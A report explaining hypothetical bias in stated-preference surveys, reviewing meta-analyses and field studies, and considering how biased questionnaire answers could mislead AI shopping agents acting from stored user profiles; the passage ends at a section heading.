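# Hypothetical bias in scenario questionnaires and what it means for AI assistants that act for people

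## What is hypothetical bias, and where would an AI assistant meet it?

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people choose or say they would pay in an imagined situation and what they choose or pay in a more realistic one. Economists have studied it for decades because governments and firms rely on surveys to value things that nobody can buy yet, such as a cleaner river or a new rail line. The same difference can arise when an AI assistant shops, books or writes for someone using a stored description of what that person once said they would want.

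Suppose a user fills in a questionnaire while setting up an assistant. One question describes two dishwashers that are identical except that one is quieter and costs more, and the user picks the quieter one. A month later the user's old dishwasher breaks, and the assistant orders a quiet model for $690 instead of an otherwise identical one for $600. If the user had been buying it in a shop, they would have chosen the cheaper one. The assistant followed the user's answer, so the user paid $90 more for a feature that mattered less to them than the answer suggested.

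### The basic terms

Economists sort evidence about preferences by whether anything was at stake when the person gave it.

- A stated preference is a preference that an observer infers from what a person says, in a survey answer or an instruction. Sample question: "Does a quiet dishwasher matter to you?"
- A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses when the choice has consequences. Sample question, which a receipt can answer: "Which dishwasher did you buy, and what did you pay?"
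- Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up in money for a good or a feature of it. Sample question: "What is the largest surcharge at which you would still take the quieter model?"
- Contingent valuation is a survey method in which the researcher describes a good and asks what the respondent would pay for it. Sample question: "Would you pay $25 a year for a programme that plants trees along your town's streets?"
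- A discrete choice experiment is a survey method in which respondents choose repeatedly between described options, and the researcher works out from the pattern how much each feature weighs. Sample question: "Which would you buy: the quiet model at $690, the standard model at $600, or neither?"

In this report, a scenario questionnaire is any set of questions about what people would choose or how they would judge in imagined situations. A profile is the stored description of a user's preferences that an assistant consults when it acts. A real choice is one whose outcome the chooser receives or pays for. Researchers usually use real choices as the benchmark for hypothetical answers.

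### From choices to weights

Respondents in a discrete choice experiment never name a price for a feature, so the researcher needs a model to get from their choices to a value. The standard one treats the appeal of an option, its utility, as a weighted sum of its features plus a random part that stands for everything the researcher cannot see:

V = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₚ·price

Here V is the part of utility that the researcher can describe, each x is the amount of a feature, each w is its weight, and the price weight wₚ is negative. Under the usual assumption about the random part, the probability that a person picks option A over option B takes the logit form:

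P(A) = exp(μ·V(A)) / [exp(μ·V(A)) + exp(μ·V(B))]

The scale term μ expresses how closely choices follow the weights. Near zero, people choose as if tossing a coin. When μ is large, they almost always take the option with the higher V. Willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the price weight, with the sign turned round:

Willingness to pay for feature 1 = −w₁ / wₚ

For the two dishwashers, suppose the questionnaire yields a weight of 1.2 for quietness and −0.01 for each dollar of price. Willingness to pay for quietness is 1.2 / 0.01, or $120. The quiet machine costs $90 more, which lowers its utility by 0.9, so its utility is still 0.3 higher than the standard machine's. With μ at 1, the model predicts that the user picks the quiet machine 57% of the time. Now suppose that in real purchases the weight on quietness is only 0.6. Willingness to pay drops to $60, the quiet machine's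 utility is 0.3 lower than the standard machine's, and the predicted probability falls to 43%. An assistant that always takes the option with the higher V would buy the quiet machine on the first set of weights and the standard one on the second.

The bias ratio is the hypothetical value divided by the real value, and here it is 2. The figures are made up, but *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021), a two-part review, reports a range of 1.2 to 3.13 from earlier meta-analyses.

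The scale term can produce a different kind of gap. If the weight on quietness is 1.2 in both settings, but people follow their weights more closely in the survey (μ = 3) than in the shop (μ = 1), the quiet model gets 71% of such choices in the survey and 57% in the shop. Willingness to pay is $120 in both, because μ multiplies every weight and cancels in the ratio. Comparing market shares would therefore show a bias that comparing willingness to pay would not. A change in the ratio of the weights can alter what an assistant buys. A change in scale alone leaves the ranking of the options, and so the purchase, the same, though the assistant may be too sure of it.

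### A definition that presumes no direction

Researchers have defined hypothetical bias in conflicting ways. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues gather about thirty earlier definitions in the second part of their review, and many of these specify the direction of the error. Brown and Taylor (2000), for example, wrote of people overstating the value of a public good when payment is not binding. But in transport research the error is often in the opposite direction. Krčál and colleagues (2019) wrote that most studies find a substantially lower value of saved travel time in surveys than in observed trips. A definition limited to overstatement would exclude those findings.

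Haghani and colleagues instead propose defining hypothetical bias as a deviation in a measure chosen in advance, caused by collecting choices in a hypothetical setting rather than a more realistic one. The deviation may go up or down. The measure may concern one person (such as whether the model predicted their choice) or a whole sample (such as market share or average willingness to pay). The benchmark must be more realistic than the survey, but it doesn't have to be everyday life.

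The choice of measure matters, as the scale example shows. Haghani and colleagues note that data from unpaid surveys typically contain the least random error and data from natural settings the most, so a researcher who compares raw weights across the two can mistake a difference in noise for a difference in preferences. They recommend comparing ratios such as willingness to pay, which avoid this problem. Contingent valuation is simpler because a researcher can divide the amount people say they would pay by the amount they actually pay.

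Some other errors would look the same to the owner of the unwanted dishwasher. The user may have worded the answer poorly, writing only "quiet" when they meant "quiet enough to run at night". The answer may have been right but gone out of date because the user has since moved to a house with a separate kitchen. Or the AI model may have read a mild liking for quiet as an order to ignore the price. None of these is hypothetical bias, because none arises from the question being hypothetical. To isolate the bias, a researcher has to keep the wording, the date and the interpreter the same and change only how real the choice is. Economists already make part of this distinction, since, as Haghani and colleagues observe, they usually treat stability over time as a matter of reliability and study it separately from validity.

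### Five degrees of realism

"More realistic" is a broad term, and Haghani and colleagues divide it into five classes. They illustrate these with a driver's choice of route, which researchers study to find out what people would pay to save time. The last column shows how many studies used each class as the benchmark for hypothetical answers.

| Class | Setting | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
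| I | Choice experiment without consequences | Online survey about imagined routes | None; always the hypothetical side |
| II | Choice experiment with real or partly real consequences | Driving simulator where participants sit through the travel time and face real toll costs | 39 |
| III | Choice experiment in a field setting | Participants drive their own cars on trips that the researcher specifies | 7 |
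| IV | Field choices that people report, or know someone is recording | Routes drawn on a map, or GPS devices in participants' cars | 16 |
| V | Field choices that people make without knowing of any observer | Location data from mobile phone operators | 7 |

Most tests compare Class I with Class II. One reason is that data for the higher classes often don't exist. Researchers use choice experiments largely to study options that are not on the market, and, as Haghani and colleagues point out, there are no purchase records for an option or feature that does not yet exist. For example, researchers have run many surveys on what people would pay for a self-driving car, but it is unclear how any conventional test could check the answers. The best substitute Haghani and colleagues can suggest is to survey people straight after a test drive and compare their answers with those of a group that had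 no test drive.

Field data, where they exist, have their own problems. People who report past choices forget some and describe others too favourably, and people who carry a tracking device may behave differently because of it. Recording behaviour without people knowing they are being studied avoids both problems, but the researcher no longer controls which options they face.

Class II is much easier to arrange. The researcher gives one group the plain survey and another group the same questions, with a warning that one answer, drawn at random, will be binding. Nothing else differs, so any difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to the warning. However, the binding choices tend to be somewhat artificial. In the environmental studies that Haghani and colleagues reviewed, the binding choice was almost always a donation, which participants usually paid out of money they had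 received in the laboratory. It is also hard to make a survey respondent's choice of car binding, let alone their choice of a public infrastructure project.

An assistant that spends its user's own money in an ordinary shop works at the level of Class IV or V. Most of the evidence comes from well below that level and measures the effect of adding some stakes to a survey. It indicates the direction and rough size of the bias, but may not capture the full difference between people's answers to a questionnaire and their purchases in a shop.

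### Agents on sale in late 2026

Personal agents reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, and OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September as a feature of ChatGPT. The user gives either agent a goal in ordinary language, and it works toward that goal across the user's apps from its own cloud computer.

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. It keeps working after the user closes the app, offers suggestions unprompted, and acts on details the user mentioned only once. It must ask before sending an email or making a purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, each purchase in the UK needs separate approval, even when the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method.

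*OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026) reports that a Dot's user gives it a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. On 2 December OpenAI opened the service, which had required a $100 plan, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what it may do unasked. A Dot can notice that the internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. It can notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. It can also watch for apartments that fit the user's budget and preferences, which depends on having those preferences right.

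A profile for such an agent could draw on three sources: answers to scenarios, written instructions and past behaviour. OpenAI and Meta have described learning from the second and third. According to an OpenAI account of ChatGPT's memory, an early version saved facts mostly on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and a version from April 2025 also compiles memories automatically from past chats. A Dot starts from that memory and then "learns how you like to work", according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The company's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a Dot learns more about the user's preferences, way of thinking and standards the longer the two work together. Users can also set preferences by writing Custom Rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Meta also mentions learning from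 conversations. None of these accounts mentions scenario questionnaires, and the dishwasher case does not describe how Muse or Dots work.

Like economists, a developer might still want a questionnaire because it can cover choices the user has never faced. Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both agents can reach a user's emails. Order confirmations in those emails are a decent record of revealed preferences, whether or not either product uses them that way, but they don't show what the user would want in a first dishwasher or a first apartment.

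Written instructions can rest on real choices or on guesses. "Never book a flight with a connection" may sum up years of travel. It may also be a guess about a situation the user has not met, written without seeing a fare, which makes it open to the same error as a survey answer. The same is true of a remark that the user makes once in conversation and the agent later acts on.

For now, the approval screen offers some protection. In ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature for US subscribers, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The user is making a real choice and can see the price, but only for the items the agent proposes. If the agent has already dropped the $600 dishwasher because the profile gives quietness too much weight,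 the user approves or rejects the $690 one without seeing the alternative.

OpenAI expects to loosen even this check. Steele quotes the company as saying that users will eventually delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, product categories or time periods they approve beforehand. A user who allows up to $700 for "a quiet dishwasher" months before the old one breaks is answering a hypothetical question, and would not be asked later whether the quiet is worth $90.

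## How much do people overstate what they would pay?

In a typical experiment, people say they would pay about a third more than they pay when the money is real. The average across experiments is two to three times the real amount, because a few experiments found very large gaps. Both figures describe groups of people, not individuals.

### How a test works

Researchers ask the same question about one good in a hypothetical condition and in a real one, where people actually pay for the good and receive it. They calculate the bias ratio from the average amounts in the two conditions. Some researchers ask the same people both questions, but most use a separate group for each.

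The real condition needs a payment rule that doesn't reward low bids. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes the two most common ones. In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, each participant states a maximum price, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Participants whose maximum is at least as high as the drawn price must buy the good at that price, and the others cannot buy it.

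Suppose a mug is worth $8 to one participant in such a lottery. If they state $12 and the draw is $10, they must pay $10 for an $8 mug. If they state $5 and the draw is $6, they miss the chance to buy an $8 mug for $6. Stating $8 avoids both mistakes. In the hypothetical version of the lottery, they never have to pay, so they lose nothing by stating $12.

Brown and Taylor (2000) ran one of the best-known comparisons, on what people would pay to protect sensitive rainforest land. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (2019), give the average amounts:

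| | Hypothetical | Real | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | $27.97 | $3.23 | 8.7 |
| Men | $72.22 | $6.14 | 11.8 |

The hypothetical answers overstated both the amounts people would give and the difference between men and women. The amounts men said they would give were 2.6 times as large as women's, but their actual payments were 1.9 times as large.

These ratios are extreme, and the one for men is the highest of the 84 that Kanya and colleagues calculated from average amounts. They also list the experiment among the few that asked the hypothetical question in interviews and the real one by mail, so the change of method may explain part of the gap. Real payments are also an imperfect measure of how much people value a rainforest, because someone who values its protection at $20 can give $3 and leave the rest to other people. Part of a large ratio for a good of this kind may therefore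 reflect free-riding in the real condition rather than exaggeration in the hypothetical one.

### The meta-analyses

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. List and Gallet published an early one on hypothetical bias in 2001. Murphy, Allen and colleagues used stricter rules for including studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). Penn and Hu assembled the largest dataset for *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018). Kanya and colleagues, and Schmidt and Bijmolt, published the next meta-analyses, followed by Atozou, Tamini and colleagues with *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (2020).

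| Meta-analysis | Studies | Observations | Mean ratio | Other summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | About 3 | |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | Median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | 908 | Almost 2 | |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers | 84 | 3.2 | 1.79 when weighted by precision |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt (consumer goods only) | 77 | 115 | | 1.21, from averaged logarithms |
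| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | Median 1.41 |

The six are not independent because they use many of the same experiments. An observation is one comparison of a hypothetical value with a real one, and a single study can supply many.

List and Gallet's factor of three did not hold up well when Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003) checked it against the original studies in a working paper. They found 16 apparent coding errors and could not locate two of the observations. Correcting the errors changed little. But two ratios, 28.20 and 25.79, came from a single study of willingness to accept, which is the least money a person would take to give something up. That study also used an open question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones. Those two ratios alone add about 0.9 to a simple average over 58 observations.

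Murphy and colleagues therefore included only studies that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same question format for hypothetical and real payments. Of the 59 studies they had found, 28 qualified.

Penn and Hu's result comes from *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), a press release from Hu's university. In it, Hu cautions that a factor of two could be an underestimate, because the "real" spending also took place in experiments, for example in a classroom set up to look like a shop.

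Kanya and colleagues work in health economics but searched for studies in all fields. Of their 159 comparisons, 36 concerned health goods such as treated mosquito nets, 60 concerned the environment, and the rest were mostly household and personal goods. Some studies recorded only how many people said yes at a given price. For these, Kanya and colleagues estimate that the odds of a yes were 2.37 times as high in the hypothetical condition as in the real one. If 30% of people would really buy at some price, an odds ratio of that size means that about 50% would say they would. Odds ratios therefore shouldn't be averaged together with ratios of dollar amounts.

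### Why "a third too much" and "two to three times" are both correct

A few of the ratios are much larger than the rest. In the data of Murphy and colleagues, half lie between 0.85 and 1.50, and 70% are below 2, but the highest is 25.08. The ten largest average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54, which gives an overall mean of 2.60, well above what most of the studies found. The size of the top ten hardly affects the median, the middle value when the ratios are in order. An older review by Harrison and Rutström shows a similar pattern, with a mean overstatement of about 300% and a median nearer 67%.

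Murphy and colleagues looked for a common feature among the studies with very large ratios and found no systematic pattern, so it would be wrong to discard those studies as bad data. A designer who plans for the median case would be unprepared for the minority of questions on which people overstate by a factor of five or ten, and would have no reliable way to tell which questions those are.

The median also depends on how researchers select and combine observations. Sinden (1988), which found little bias, supplies 17 of the 83 observations in Murphy and colleagues' analysis. To keep any one study from dominating, they averaged similar observations within each study, which left 45 observations with a median of 1.50 and a mean of 3.26. Atozou and colleagues included 171 observations from surveys that took some step to reduce the bias. Without those, their median rises from 1.41 to 1.58 and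 their mean from 2.11 to 2.52. These higher figures are the better guide to a questionnaire that takes no such step.

Kanya and colleagues' average ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.79 when they give more weight to precise comparisons and leave out 30 that lacked the necessary statistics. They also estimate that 97% of the variation among the remaining ratios reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so no single average describes a typical study well.

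Schmidt and Bijmolt have the lowest result, partly because they average the logarithms of the studies' ratios. If one study has a ratio of 2 and another has a ratio of 0.5, the plain average is 1.25, which suggests overstatement, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a ratio of 1. Logarithms treat doubling and halving as equal and opposite, and they reduce the influence of very large ratios. Schmidt and Bijmolt also excluded two extreme comparisons. In one, by Neill and colleagues (1994), people's hypothetical offers averaged $109 and their real offers averaged $12.

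Their figure of 21% may be too low. They define their measure as the natural logarithm of the bias ratio, and an average of 0.1889 on that scale corresponds to a ratio of 1.21. But the value they print for the $109 and $12 comparison, 0.9582, is the base-10 logarithm of 109/12. The natural logarithm is 2.21. The value they print for the other excluded comparison is also in base 10. If they calculated the remaining 115 the same way, the average ratio is 10^0.1889, or about 1.54, which would put consumer goods close to the medians in the other meta-analyses.

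### Goods, questions and amounts

An assistant mostly buys private goods, which one person owns and uses. Many of the experiments concern public goods, such as a forest or a cleaner river, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid. Findings differ on whether the bias is larger for public goods. In Kanya and colleagues, the raw average ratio is 4.92 for purely public goods and 2.49 for purely private ones. List and Gallet also found more bias for public goods, as did Penn and Hu. However, Atozou and colleagues, who allowed for similarities among observations from the same study, found no significant difference, with median ratios of 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. They also report that Foster and Burrows, in *Hypothetical bias* (2017), a meta-analysis of 78 studies, found more bias for private goods.

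One reason for the disagreement is that researchers use referendums for public goods and Vickrey auctions for private ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the good from that of the question. The question format does seem to matter. In the data of Kanya and colleagues, the average ratio is 5.10 for hypothetical open questions ("What is the most you would pay?"), 3.08 for yes-or-no questions at a stated price, and 1.15 for referendum questions, though the last figure comes from only eight comparisons.

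Murphy and colleagues likewise found less bias when people chose from given answers than when they had to name an amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the reverse for consumer goods. Values inferred from choices between products were further from real payments than the amounts people named directly were.

Some studies also changed the question format between the hypothetical and real conditions. Kanya and colleagues count 39 of 159 comparisons that did this, including most of the health comparisons. For example, a researcher might ask an open question in the survey and then offer the good at a fixed price. The gap then combines the effect of real money with the effect of a different question, and readers cannot tell from the published ratio how much each contributed.

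Murphy and colleagues concluded that the size of the hypothetical amount best predicted the bias. Their basic equation predicts a ratio of hypothetical to real amounts of 1.84 for a hypothetical answer of $7.18 and 2.59 for one of $26.55. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because anything that raises the hypothetical amount also raises the ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt avoided that problem by using the real amount as the predictor, and found that the ratio rose by only about 0.02% for each extra dollar. An extra $500 would raise it by roughly a tenth, though the evidence for any increase is weak.

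The experiments provide little evidence about expensive purchases. In the data of Murphy and colleagues, half of the hypothetical amounts are below $7.18, and the largest is $301. Applying these ratios to a $690 dishwasher assumes that people overstate what they would pay for appliances about as much as they do for cheap goods in a laboratory.

### Where the gap is small or absent

Overstatement is common but not universal. Harrison and Rutström found it in 34 of 39 observations. In 16 of the 115 comparisons in Schmidt and Bijmolt, people offered less when the payment was hypothetical than when it was real.

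Johnston (2006) compared a survey on bringing public water to a Rhode Island village with a binding referendum on the same question, a more realistic benchmark than most, and found little or no hypothetical bias. The two took place more than a month apart, and residents were deciding on something that would affect their own homes and bills. Unlike people who decline to donate, people who vote no in a referendum cannot count on their neighbours to pay for the project while they enjoy it for free. This removes one reason for real payments to fall below what people think a good is worth.

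The result shows that a survey can predict how a community will vote. It is weaker evidence that the amounts people name are accurate, because a vote shows only whether each person accepts one price. A resident who would pay at most $300 a year but says $600 would still vote yes to a $200 charge, so the vote would not reveal the exaggeration.

Evidence for ordinary shopping is less clear. Dickie, Fisher and Gerking (1987) compared hypothetical and real purchases of pints of strawberries and concluded that the two were consistent. Harrison and Rutström later re-examined the data and got mixed results, with hypothetical values on average 58% above real ones.

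That disagreement is partly about what counts as a match. Authors judged the hypothetical answers valid in 33 of the 159 comparisons that Kanya and colleagues reviewed. But they often gave no criterion, and different authors drew opposite conclusions from similar ratios. A study with few participants can also miss a real gap, so "no significant difference" is weaker evidence of a match than a ratio close to 1 in a large sample.

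### Differences between people

Hypothetical answers can get the average wrong but the differences between people right, or the reverse. Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014), in *An addendum to: a meta-analysis of hypothetical bias in stated preference valuation*, therefore went back to the studies that Murphy and colleagues had used and recorded the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how far people's amounts typically lie from the group's average. In 42 comparisons that reported the full spread of amounts, the standard deviation of the real values was on average 0.58 times that of the hypothetical ones. This ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.51, so in some comparisons the real values were more spread out.

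The amounts people say they would pay in a survey usually vary more from person to person than the amounts they actually pay. Suppose the amounts that users say they would pay for a quiet dishwasher have a standard deviation of $50. A user who is $50 above the average and another who is $50 below it appear to be $100 apart. If the standard deviation of users' real values is 0.58 times as large, or $29, and these two are still one standard deviation above and below the average, they are $58 apart. An assistant that acts for a couple and weighs what each partner says a feature is worth could give too much weight to the partner who names bigger numbers.

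Much of the extra spread in hypothetical answers may be a by-product of the overstatement. If everyone stated twice what they would really pay, the standard deviation would double too, so the real spread would be 0.5 times the hypothetical one. The baseline case of Stefani and colleagues' regression predicts a similar ratio, 0.56, for a study with a bias ratio of 2. If everyone did overstate by the same factor, the answers would still show how much one person would pay relative to another. Someone who said they would pay twice as much as their partner would also pay twice as much in the shop.

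Spread also includes random error. In the 16 comparisons that isolate a statistical model's error term, the real-to-hypothetical ratio averages 0.90, which suggests slightly less noise in the real condition. Haghani and colleagues, by contrast, describe unpaid surveys as the least noisy source. But Stefani and colleagues compared surveys mostly with controlled experiments, while Haghani and colleagues also considered choices in natural settings, where much more varies from one decision to the next.

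Neither the average nor the spread can show whether a common factor is at work. Here are three invented people and two ways in which they might have answered a survey:

| | Real value | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $10 | $20 | $60 |
| Ben | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| Chloe | $30 | $60 | $40 |
| Average | $20 | $40 | $40 |

Both surveys have a bias ratio of 2, and their answers have the same standard deviation. In survey A everyone states twice their real value, so halving each answer recovers it exactly. In survey B Ana overstates by a factor of six, Ben is accurate, and Chloe overstates by a third. Halving these answers would leave Ana's much too high and make Ben's accurate answer too low. Ana would also still appear to care most, although she cares least.

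Most published experiments cannot distinguish these cases. In about 86% of the observations that Atozou and colleagues collected, different people answered the hypothetical and the real question, so researchers cannot calculate a ratio for any individual. Asking the same people both questions would help, but the first answer may influence the second. Murphy and colleagues found smaller gaps in studies that did this and suggested that participants might be trying to stay consistent, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt found larger gaps.

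The owner of the quiet dishwasher said they would pay $120 extra for it, and the surcharge was $90. Dividing $120 by Schmidt and Bijmolt's 1.21 gives $99, so the quiet model is still worth buying. Dividing by Murphy and colleagues' median of 1.35 gives $89, just below the surcharge, so it is no longer worth buying. Dividing by Atozou and colleagues' mean of 2.11 gives $57, which makes the standard model clearly the better choice. The purchase depends on which average the designer picks, and none of the three is an estimate for this particular user.

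## Do choices between described options predict real choices?

Many of the experiments behind these averages asked people to name an amount or to accept a single price. A designer can instead run a discrete choice experiment, in which users pick between described options. How well this works depends on the field and on what the assistant needs to know. In several experiments, people's survey choices showed fairly well how much they valued one version of a product over another, but overstated how often they would buy the product at all. In others, the estimated values of individual features were also wrong.

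### Choosing instead of naming a price

Shoppers often compare priced products but rarely have to work out the most they would pay. A choice question also shows the price next to the other features, where it is harder to overlook. Choice questions are also harder to answer strategically. Someone who wants to keep a price down can name a low number when asked the most they would pay, but when several features change at once, it is less obvious which choice would help. Haghani and colleagues report this last argument but add that some respondents in choice experiments still deliberately misrepresent their preferences.

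Some errors also cancel out in a comparison. Suppose that imaginary spending makes any purchase more appealing than it would be in a shop, by an amount c. With the real weights from the dishwasher example, and with the standard machine exactly as appealing as buying nothing, the utilities in the survey are:

V(quiet) = −0.3 + c

V(standard) = 0 + c

V(neither) = 0

If c is 0, the logit model predicts that 64% of people buy a machine and that 43% of the buyers choose the quiet one. If c is 1, 83% buy a machine, and the share of buyers who choose the quiet one is still 43%. This error would make an assistant buy too readily if it decides for itself whether the old dishwasher needs replacing, but it would not affect an assistant told to replace a broken one.

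Underweighting price is a more serious problem. People who don't have to pay may give the price less thought, and if the weight on each dollar shrinks from −0.01 to −0.005 while the other weights stay the same, willingness to pay for every feature doubles. The profile would still show correctly whether the user cares more about quietness or energy use, but it would overstate how much money both are worth to them.

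Repeated choices are also tiring, and Haghani and colleagues list several shortcuts that respondents take, such as declining every option without considering them. Luchini and Watson (2014) ran a choice experiment in which they set the cash value of each option to the participant, so every question had a right answer. Participants often failed to choose the option that paid most, and using real money did little to improve their choices.

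The meta-analyses disagree about whether choosing is less biased overall. Little and colleagues (2012), whom Haghani and colleagues cite, found no statistical support for a difference.

### Fifty-seven tests in four fields

For the first part of their review, Haghani and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed articles that compared a hypothetical choice experiment with a more realistic setting. They found 57 in applied economics, which they note is a small fraction of all published choice experiments. "Mixed" in the table below means one measure showed a significant bias and another did not.

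| Field | Tests | Bias | Mixed | No bias | Usual benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 | Binding donations |
| Consumer goods | 18 | 11 | 4 | 3 | Binding purchases, mostly of food |
| Health | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Actual decisions about care |
| Transport | 14 | 11 | 1 | 2 | Observed trips and laboratory choices |
| Total | 57 | 31 | 8 | 18 | |

These are counts of statistically significant differences, which small studies can miss. The fields also test differently. Health researchers almost always compared people's answers with what the same people later did, which is more realistic than a laboratory purchase. But several checked only whether the survey predicted who would accept a treatment or test, which is easy when nearly everyone accepts.

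Haghani and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors may take questions about health more seriously than shoppers take questions about products such as pasta. They also point out that the two transport studies that found no hypothetical bias, both about evacuation routes, involved no money. The same team ran both studies, so any link between money and bias is still tentative.

Offering "neither" as an option does not remove hypothetical bias. Eight of the eleven consumer experiments that found the bias had included a "neither" or status quo option. Predictions can also be accurate only for a short time. Araña and León (2013) used a choice experiment on corporate social responsibility to predict market shares. Their predictions were accurate for the first month but not later, which they attributed more to consumers learning and adapting than to the questions being hypothetical.

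### Sydney drivers under a real charge

Most of these tests compare group averages, which cannot show how many people a survey misdescribes. Fifer, Rose and Greaves (2014) tried to count them in *Hypothetical bias in Stated Choice Experiments: Is it a problem?*

Researchers tracked 148 Sydney motorists by GPS for ten weeks. The first five weeks established how each person normally drove. In the second five, drivers paid a base rate per kilometre of 20 cents if they were aged 17 to 30 and 15 cents if they were older. The charge also depended on speeding and the time of day. Each driver started with enough money to cover their usual driving and kept whatever was left. For example, at 15 cents a kilometre, someone who usually drove 1,000 km would start with $150. If they drove only 600 km, they would pay $90 and keep $60.

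The survey offered drivers the same trade. In each question, they could keep their recorded trips and pay the full charge, or pick one of two alternatives with a lower charge in return for changes such as driving fewer kilometres or speeding less. They answered four questions for each type of trip they made (work, shopping and personal business, or social). About half took the survey before experiencing the charge and half afterwards.

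Fifer and colleagues then checked each driver in three ways:

- They compared the value the driver put on a kilometre in the survey with the value implied by their driving.
- They used the driver's survey weights to work out whether the change in their driving had left them better off. If the weights implied a loss, they counted the driver as biased.
- They used the same weights to predict whether the driver would make the change. A probability below 50% counted as biased.

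Between one in five and one in two drivers showed hypothetical bias, depending on the measure and the cut-off. Some changed their behaviour in the survey but not on the road, and others did the reverse.

These shares probably also include other kinds of error. Fifer and colleagues assumed that every change in driving was a deliberate response to the charge, but a driver who fell ill in the second period would also have driven less. To limit this problem, they ignored changes below a single cut-off. The study compared only the two periods and had no uncharged group to show how much people's driving varies anyway. The charge was also milder than an ordinary toll because it came out of a payment from the researchers.

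The experiment also tested two remedies. About half of the drivers, chosen at random, first read a cheap talk script, which warned that people often answer such surveys differently from how they act. After making their choices, drivers answered a certainty follow-up, rating how sure they were on a scale from 0 to 10. Fifer and colleagues classed drivers who averaged 8 or more as certain.

The script had little effect by itself. Among drivers who had read it, those who were certain showed less bias in almost every comparison, though the difference was not always significant. Those who remained unsure after reading it were more likely to make a different choice on the road from the one they had stated. The script also had less effect on drivers who had already experienced the charge.

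Certainty was linked to lower bias on the second and third measures but not clearly on the first, and the link was strongest among drivers who had experienced the charge or read the script. Because drivers were not assigned to be certain or unsure, the follow-up shows whose answers to trust but does not improve them. Fifer and colleagues don't give the size of these effects in the article, so a designer can't tell how many wrong profiles either remedy would prevent. In a later analysis of the Sydney data, Beck and colleagues (2016) reduced the bias by modelling choices and certainty together, but found that adjusting for certainty incorrectly could make the results worse.

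### Who accepts a treatment and who declines

Health has the best record of the fields in the table above, and researchers there can often check predictions person by person. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, combined six studies with 844 such predictions. They used two measures that doctors apply to diagnostic tests. Sensitivity is the share of correct predictions among people who took up an option, and specificity is the share of correct predictions among people who declined.

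The survey answers correctly identified 88% of the people who said yes in reality (the sensitivity) but only 34% of those who said no (the specificity). Predicting "yes" for a random 88% of people would give a specificity of 12%, so the survey answers carried some information. A summary measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect was 0.60.

In total, 75% of the predictions were correct, but 76% of the people took up the option, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have done just as well. The percentages below come from Quaife and colleagues' counts for each study.

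| Study | Option | People | Predicted uptake | Actual uptake | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krucien (2015) | Two sleep apnoea treatments | 100 | 76% | 95% | 75% |
| Lambooij (2015) | Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns | 247 | 91% | 84% | 80% |
| Mohammadi (2015) | Treatment for latent tuberculosis | 204 | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Salampessy (2015) | Lifestyle programme for diabetes | 54 | 83% | 76% | 74% |
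| Ryan and Watson (2009) | Chlamydia screening | 111 | 81% | 96% | 81% |
| Chua (2016) | Health checks in pharmacies | 128 | 69% | 27% | 52% |

The tuberculosis study was the only one in which the survey did better than a guess that everyone would make the more common choice. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows in advance what the more common choice will be for a new service. But it shows that a survey can be counted as having "no bias" and still predict individual choices poorly. Haghani and colleagues count the diabetes study among those without bias, and its overall forecast was close. Yet 13 of its 54 patients did not join the programme, and the survey had predicted that nine of those 13 would.

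The vaccination and diabetes researchers had data on the real choices of only about a quarter of the people they surveyed. As Quaife and colleagues point out, if people who accept an option are easier to follow up, the surveys will seem more accurate than they are.

Low specificity would be a serious problem for an assistant that looks for deals unasked, because its user would decline most of the offers it finds. Suppose a user wants 5 out of 100 offers. At the rates in the meta-analysis, the assistant would accept 4 of those 5, along with 63 of the 95 that the user doesn't want. Real rates for shopping could be quite different, but the pharmacy study, the only one in which most people declined, is not encouraging.

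### Swiss votes on citizenship

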